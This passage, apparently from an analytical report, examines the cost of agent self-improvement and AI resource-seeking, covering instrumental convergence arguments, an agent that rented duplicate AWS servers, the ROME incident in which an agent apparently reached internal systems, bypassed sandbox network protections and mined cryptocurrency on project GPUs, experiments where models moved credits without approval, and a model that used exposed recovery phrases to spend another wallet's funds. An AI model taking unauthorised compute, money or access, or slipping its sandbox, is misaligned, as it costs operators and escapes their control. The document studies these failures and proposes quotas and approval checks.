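General self-improvement is harder to justify, because nobody knows which lessons later tasks will need. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures the "tax" of recursive self-improvement (RSI), which is the number of tokens used to improve the agent rather than to do the tasks. Agents worked through streams of tasks in order, and each task was scored before the agent could learn from it. These conditions are closer to ordinary use than a fixed benchmark is.

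Five methods of improvement were compared with an agent that never changed. ReasoningBank stores lessons from each task and retrieves them later. EvoSkill writes and tests reusable skills, while Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the scaffold. The fifth method, Simple Reflection with Notes, rewrites one note of at most 2,048 tokens after every four tasks, using excerpts from the failed ones. It doesn't test the note before using it.

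The table adds up the results for two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each run on 194 repository and command-line tasks. Token counts are in millions and include both the tasks and the improvement work.

| Method | Tasks solved, of 388 | Total tokens | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 207 | 932 | 4.5 |
| Simple note | 225 | 951 | 4.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 203 | 996 | 4.9 |
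| Meta-Harness | 217 | 2,553 | 11.8 |
| RRSI | 209 | 2,727 | 13.0 |
| EvoSkill | 210 | 3,036 | 14.5 |

The three methods that used the most tokens used more of them on improvement than on the tasks, and 75–94% of those improvement tokens went on tests. On one stream, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest old versions, compared with 182 million on the stream's 89 tasks. For the four methods other than the simple note, 24–64% of improvement tokens went on changes that no later task used.

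The note's lead of 18 solved tasks over the unchanged agent could be luck, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors if the results are independent. The differences in cost are much too large to be luck, but they are probably smaller in dollars than in tokens. About 98% of the improvement tokens in Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input tokens, and many of those may have qualified for the cached price.

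The experiment also put the compute-heavy methods at a disadvantage. It tested each update on only the last two or four tasks, far too few to detect a modest gain. The original EvoSkill uses a fixed set of test tasks, and adapting it to a stream of tasks introduced the repeated retesting. These methods might do better with larger tests, but those would use more compute. The simple note benefited because the benchmark reported which tasks had failed, information that an agent in an office often lacks.

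### When to stop

A stopping rule follows from the break-even formula. Before each batch of rounds, the operator estimates M, the number of tasks the agent will do before its next major replacement. The batch is worthwhile if

M × (gv − x) > cost of the batch,

where g is now the gain expected from that batch alone. This applies the value of a computation to self-improvement.

A batch of ten rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $2,750 on average. If the agent will do 6,000 more tasks, the batch has to add at least 46 cents of value per task to break even. If each solved task is worth $10 and running costs don't increase, the agent's success rate has to rise by at least 4.6 percentage points. Another batch is a reasonable bet if the previous one gained 6 points on tasks kept out of the search, but the operator should stop if it gained only 2. It makes sense to judge whole batches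 rather than single rounds because progress is uneven. For example, two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored lower than their own parents.

Confirming a gain of 4.6 points would take about 950 SWE-bench tasks per agent and cost $5,500 per agent, which is more than the batch itself. An operator with enough real work can avoid most of that cost by giving half of the incoming tasks to the old agent and half to the new one. The operator needs those tasks done anyway, so the main risk is extra failures if the new agent is worse. This works only if the operator can tell which tasks succeeded and failures would do no serious harm.

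Many agents will do too few tasks to recover the cost of elaborate self-improvement. If an agent handles 20 tasks a month and a solved task is worth $10, even a 30-point gain in success rate is worth only $60 a month before running costs. At that volume, it is sensible to limit self-improvement to a short note about past failures, which a person can check in a minute.

A self-improvement loop also needs a spending cap that the agent can't edit. In *Hyperagents*, the agent can see how many rounds remain, but it isn't allowed to change the number of rounds, the model or the testing code. An instruction to "keep improving" has no stopping point, and some researchers argue that such open-ended goals encourage an agent to acquire more resources.

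## When an agent seeks more compute than it was given

Resource-seeking covers overbuying and taking, but not waste. An agent overbuys when its operator lets it rent servers and it rents far more than the work needs. It takes resources when it uses compute, money or access that nobody gave it. An agent that wastes compute only uses up what it already has, though the bill can still be large. Amazon, for example, spent $1.8 million on a Claude job that went 860% over budget and failed, as Constantin reported in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (2026).

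A cap on the agent's own account limits waste and overbuying, but it doesn't limit how much compute the agent takes from others. If the agent runs its jobs on another team's account, its own bill goes down.

### The argument that most goals make resources useful

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argue that agents with very different goals would have reasons to acquire the same things, an idea called instrumental convergence. More compute lets an agent try more approaches, check more answers and do more work at once, which helps whether the goal is to prove a theorem, sell shoes or fix a bug. Nearly any capable agent would therefore have a reason to acquire compute, even if nobody had told it to.

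Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can turn left towards one final state, or right towards a junction that leads to three others. If its goal ranks the four states at random, the best one lies to the right in three cases out of four, so turning right is the best first move for most goals. In more complicated worlds, the theorem shows that if turning right keeps open a copy of everything that turning left offers, plus other options, then turning right is at least as good as turning left for at least half of all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Like an agent at the junction, an agent with money or spare compute has more options open to it.

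The proof assumes a finite number of states, all visible to an agent that always acts optimally. It also counts every shuffling of the rewards equally, although operators don't choose goals at random. An agent told to fix one bug and stop can reach its goal with little compute, however many other goals would need more.

One reply is that training doesn't fix a single goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, it shows that an agent with one of those goals would probably avoid being shut down in a new situation. This doesn't show that the agent would seek more compute, since it might avoid shutdown without doing so.

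Philosophers have also questioned how much we can predict from the argument. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires and finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices open later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but notes that we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reports that other critics argue the timing and dominance of such drives may be more constrained than the standard accounts suggest.

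How much an agent gives up to acquire resources also matters. In the junction example, the agent loses nothing by turning right. If it lost more than it could gain from having three extra states to choose from, turning left would be better.

### What happens when compute has no price

Suppose x hours of compute are worth a·ln(x) dollars to an agent, where ln is the natural logarithm, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Each hour costs λ dollars. The net benefit is

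a·ln(x) − λx.

After x hours, one more hour adds about a/x dollars of benefit. The agent should stop when this benefit equals the hourly price λ, at x = a/λ. The table shows the result for a = $20.

| Price per hour | Best amount | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 5 hours | $20 |
| $2.00 | 10 hours | $20 |
| $0.20 | 100 hours | $20 |
| Free | No best amount | $0 |

With this benefit curve, a price cut increases compute use and leaves the bill unchanged. If compute is free to the agent, each doubling adds $13.86 of benefit, so an agent that maximised the benefit would use all the compute it could reach. The operator might still be paying $2 an hour, but that affects the agent's decision only if the agent's objective includes the cost.

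In most real tasks, the benefit of more compute levels off. A bug fix, for example, can't be more than 100% certain to work. But an instruction to "keep improving" has no target and puts no price on compute, so it fits the last row of the table. An agent following it can always use more compute because smaller gains take much larger tests to confirm, as the previous section showed.

This model describes what an ideal maximiser would do, and language models often do much less. Liu and colleagues' web-research agent left most of its searches unused, although there was no penalty for using them. An agent told to keep improving may stop too early.

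Including a price in the objective would give the agent a reason to stop, but it wouldn't replace a limit on access. If the agent overestimates the benefit by a factor of 100, it will buy 1,000 hours instead of 10, spending $2,000 at $2 an hour. The price also applies only to compute the agent pays for. At 10 hours, one more hour is worth $2 to the agent, so it gains by using an hour that someone else pays for, and raising the price increases that gain.

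A limit creates a similar incentive. If the operator caps the agent at 5 hours, a sixth hour would be worth $4 to it. The cloud account or the network therefore has to enforce the limit, because the agent may exceed a limit that exists only in the prompt.

### Five large servers for a small job

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), by DN42 participant Lan Tian, describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that connects the internet's large networks. On 9 May 2026, the agent posted a request on the network's registration site. It wrote that its user had asked it to join "in order to create an index of the network", and asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. The deadline was the following week, when its Amazon Web Services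 (AWS) key would expire. Participants told it to read the registration guide.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent whose operator had given it full access to the AWS account. The agent planned to scan the network from five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of the servers. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

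Participants estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job, and a rough calculation supports them for the older IPv4 addresses. DN42's main IPv4 range has 262,144 addresses. Testing all 65,536 ports on each takes about 17 billion probes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second could send in about 32 hours. A faster scan had little value with a week available, and it could have overloaded the small rented servers on which most DN42 nodes run. Even the planned 20 gigabits per second would not have been enough for the newer IPv6 addresses. The network's range has 2^120 of them, and probing them all at that speed would take about 10^21 years.

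The five servers probably made up only a small part of the bill. Servers of that size rent for a few dollars an hour, so five would cost a few hundred dollars a day. The rest presumably came from the duplicates and other charges, such as outgoing traffic. The agent seems to have chosen servers that were far too large and then failed to notice that it already had them.

The agent overbought compute using a key that the operator had given it. The incident is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. The servers were for the scan the agent had been told to do, and InfoQ quotes its plan as calling for "redundancy and fail-over capacity", which large companies' systems normally require. A model trained on many such designs could easily copy one where it doesn't fit. Neither account mentions a spending limit in the agent's instructions, so cost may not have affected its choice. Including cost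 in its objective might have led it to choose smaller servers, but would not have prevented duplicates that it didn't know about.

Chat logs that Lan Tian published are the main source for the operator's view. According to InfoQ, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." A better agent might well have picked a smaller server, but it could still have spent as much with the same key.

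### ROME and the mining traffic

A more worrying case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba. The paper introduces ROME, a model trained with reinforcement learning for programming and other multi-step work. A program scored the model's attempts at each task, and each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems.

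The team learned of the problem from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than from the training results. Early one morning, the firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing large numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker.

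But the violations returned at irregular times during several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. In those logs, the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic. It had also connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass some of the network's protections, and used graphics processors (GPUs) assigned to the project for mining.

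The prompts didn't ask for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. The paper calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization". The team sorted the problems in its logs into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then planted similar hazards in ordinary tasks and produced examples of an agent completing those tasks safely, for use in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers also tightened the model's restrictions, a step the paper's account of the incident doesn't mention. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios' questions.

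The mining is hard to explain as a way for the agent to get money for its task. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with warnings about "convergent instrumental goals", and the paper's word "instrumental" suggests the same explanation. But cryptocurrency doesn't help an agent fix a bug or pass a test inside a sandbox. To benefit, the agent would have needed to receive the money, find something useful to buy and buy it before the attempt ended. The paper's account mentions no proceeds or purchases. Mining also used up GPU time, so it would have been counterproductive if the agent was trying to get more compute.

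The paper also doesn't show that the agent mined to get a high score, although Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says it did. If mining had raised the scores, reinforcement learning should have made it more common during training, but the team saw no clear pattern over time. The scoring program could still have rewarded some of these attempts by accident, for example because the agent also solved the task.

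Infected software is another possible cause. The team built its tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and attackers sometimes hide mining programs in software packages. Such programs may also search the local network and open a connection to the attacker, which would explain all three kinds of suspicious activity. An agent that installed an infected package would have made the tool call that led to the traffic, which matches the logs, without planning to mine. The team's later safety exercises included malicious files and vulnerable packages, so it knew of this risk, but it doesn't say whether it ruled out this cause.

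The model may also have learned to write mining commands from examples in its training data, as Live Science suggests. An outside attacker working independently of the agent seems less likely, because the traffic coincided with the agent's actions.

It isn't clear that the model was ROME. The paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, where the team used several models to produce examples, and says the team encountered it while generating recorded attempts. But it then attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report how many incidents occurred or how much GPU time they used, and it includes no transcripts. It also omits the exact commands, which would show whether the model wrote a mining command itself or ran a package that contained one.

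If the agent did start the mining itself, it took resources for a purpose nobody had approved. That would be a serious failure of control whatever the reason. But it wouldn't show that the agent was seeking compute for its task.

### What experiments have measured

The most relevant experiment, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), tested whether agents would break rules to get their work done. Two of its seven tasks involve compute. In one, a team's cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is short, and the agent could move credits from another team without the finance department's required approval. In the other, the agent has to submit a GPU job before a deadline and could use a higher-quota account that isn't assigned to it. The remaining five tasks offer shortcuts such as tampering with shutdown controls or moving money into a restricted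 reserve to pass an audit.

Ten models tried each task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. After each run, software checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Agents took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%, after the researchers reclassified two runs by hand. The table gives the number for each condition. The paper reports the numbers for the baseline and the blocked route, and the others are calculated from its percentages and the total.

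| Condition | Shortcut allowed? | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 4 |
| Agent is monitored | No | 6 |
| Vague rules | Unclear | 14 |
| Success is critical | No | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | No | 3 |
| Shortcut is useful | Yes | 17 |
| Shortcut is useless | Yes | 1 |
| Official route is blocked | No | 37 |

In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules permitted the shortcut. Where the rules clearly forbade it, agents took the shortcut in 54 of 1,050 runs, and 37 of those were in the condition where the official route was blocked. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference.

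The results support part of the argument for instrumental convergence. Agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so usefulness affected what they did. But they rarely took resources they could do without. The logs supported the finding in 83 cases. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the rules or a document describing them before taking the shortcut.

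Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route was blocked in the cloud-budget task, GLM-5.1 saved what it could, then moved 500 credits from another team to cover the shortfall and said the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Models rarely used another account to get GPU time. The task that tested this was one of four that together had only 13 cases in 960 runs.

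*OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar incident at OpenAI. A research model lacked funds for work on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, so it used publicly exposed recovery phrases to get into another wallet and spend the funds there. Test funds have no real value, but the model still took them without permission. Unlike the mining traffic, the funds had an obvious use in the model's work.

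Alparslan and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. They gave 76 test scenarios to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. Preference training raised the share of answers with such reasoning from 25.0% to 38.2%. The share reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the final version.

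The fall is more certain than the peak. Between the first and last versions, 13 answers stopped showing such reasoning and three started to. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 50. The paper's own probabilities are similar, although its abstract and main text give different figures for the same tests. At the peak, a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers, little better than a coin toss. The scenarios covered hacking, deception, evading shutdown and making copies of the model, but not acquiring compute, and they tested what the model wrote rather than what it did with tools. The results can't explain what happened with ROME, but they show that more reinforcement learning doesn't always increase such behaviour.

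None of these experiments tests whether agents rent more compute than a job needs. Researchers could give agents a job known to need only one server, offer them 1, 10 or 100 servers at varying prices, and record how many they rent. If agents rented more as the supply grew, that would be much better evidence of resource-seeking than a large bill. Telling some agents to finish the job and others to keep improving the result would test whether open-ended instructions increase the effect.

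### Limits on acquiring resources

The table considers how five remedies would have worked in the two incidents.

| Remedy | DN42 | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| A goal with an end point | Little help, because the index already had one | Little help, because the tasks already had one |
| A price in the objective | Perhaps smaller servers, but no protection against unnoticed duplicates | Little help if the agent ran infected software |
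| A quota on servers | Would have stopped the duplicates | No help, because the GPUs were already running |
| Approval for new resources | Would have shown the operator the plan before any spending | No help, because the agent made no request |
| Limits on network access | Little help, because the scan needed a connection | Could have blocked the mining traffic |

An agent whose goal has an end point doesn't need endless compute, but it may still have a use for it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it could go on counting them forever. Putting a price on each check solves this problem. Suppose a task is worth $10, there is a 5% chance the agent has made a mistake, and each check costs 2 cents and halves the remaining chance. The first check is worth 25 cents and the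 fourth about 3 cents, but the fifth is worth less than 2 cents, so the agent should stop after four. If checks were free, it would never have a reason to stop. The operator can get much the same result by asking for 99% confidence and setting a maximum number of checks.

Quotas work even when the agent's judgement is poor. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends rules that prevent an agent's account from renting expensive types of server. Such a rule would have blocked the large servers in the DN42 plan. But an agent that repeats its set-up template could still rent hundreds of small ones, so the operator also needs to limit their number. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent's work, so that strict limits don't restrict anyone else.

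The operator should also restrict each key to the services the agent uses. InfoQ describes a three-person company that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its keys. Its application used only Claude Haiku, but the keys gave access to every model. An agent that made a mistake with the same keys could have run up a similar bill.

Spending alerts come too late for a fast-moving agent because AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours old. AWS records when a server is created within minutes, so an alert on that event gives the operator time to act. If the DN42 bill had built up evenly over a day, it would have grown by $272 an hour. At that rate, stopping the agent after 15 minutes would have limited the bill to $68.

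Approval is useful when an agent may need more than its quota. At the earlier estimate of $2 per decision, approval is cheap for a new server but far too expensive for every model call. The request should give the server's hourly price, how long the agent needs it and what the agent already has running. An operator who saw that the agent already had five large servers would have had good reason to refuse another five.

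A quota should come with a way to ask for more. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37, so a limit that leaves an agent stuck might lead it to try other accounts. The researchers repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. A reminder of the rules or a clear boundary in the prompt had the same effect. The samples are small, but chance alone would rarely produce differences that large.

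Most of the remaining cases came from the cloud-budget task, where the transfer tool still worked without finance approval. An operator could prevent those cases by making the tool require that approval.
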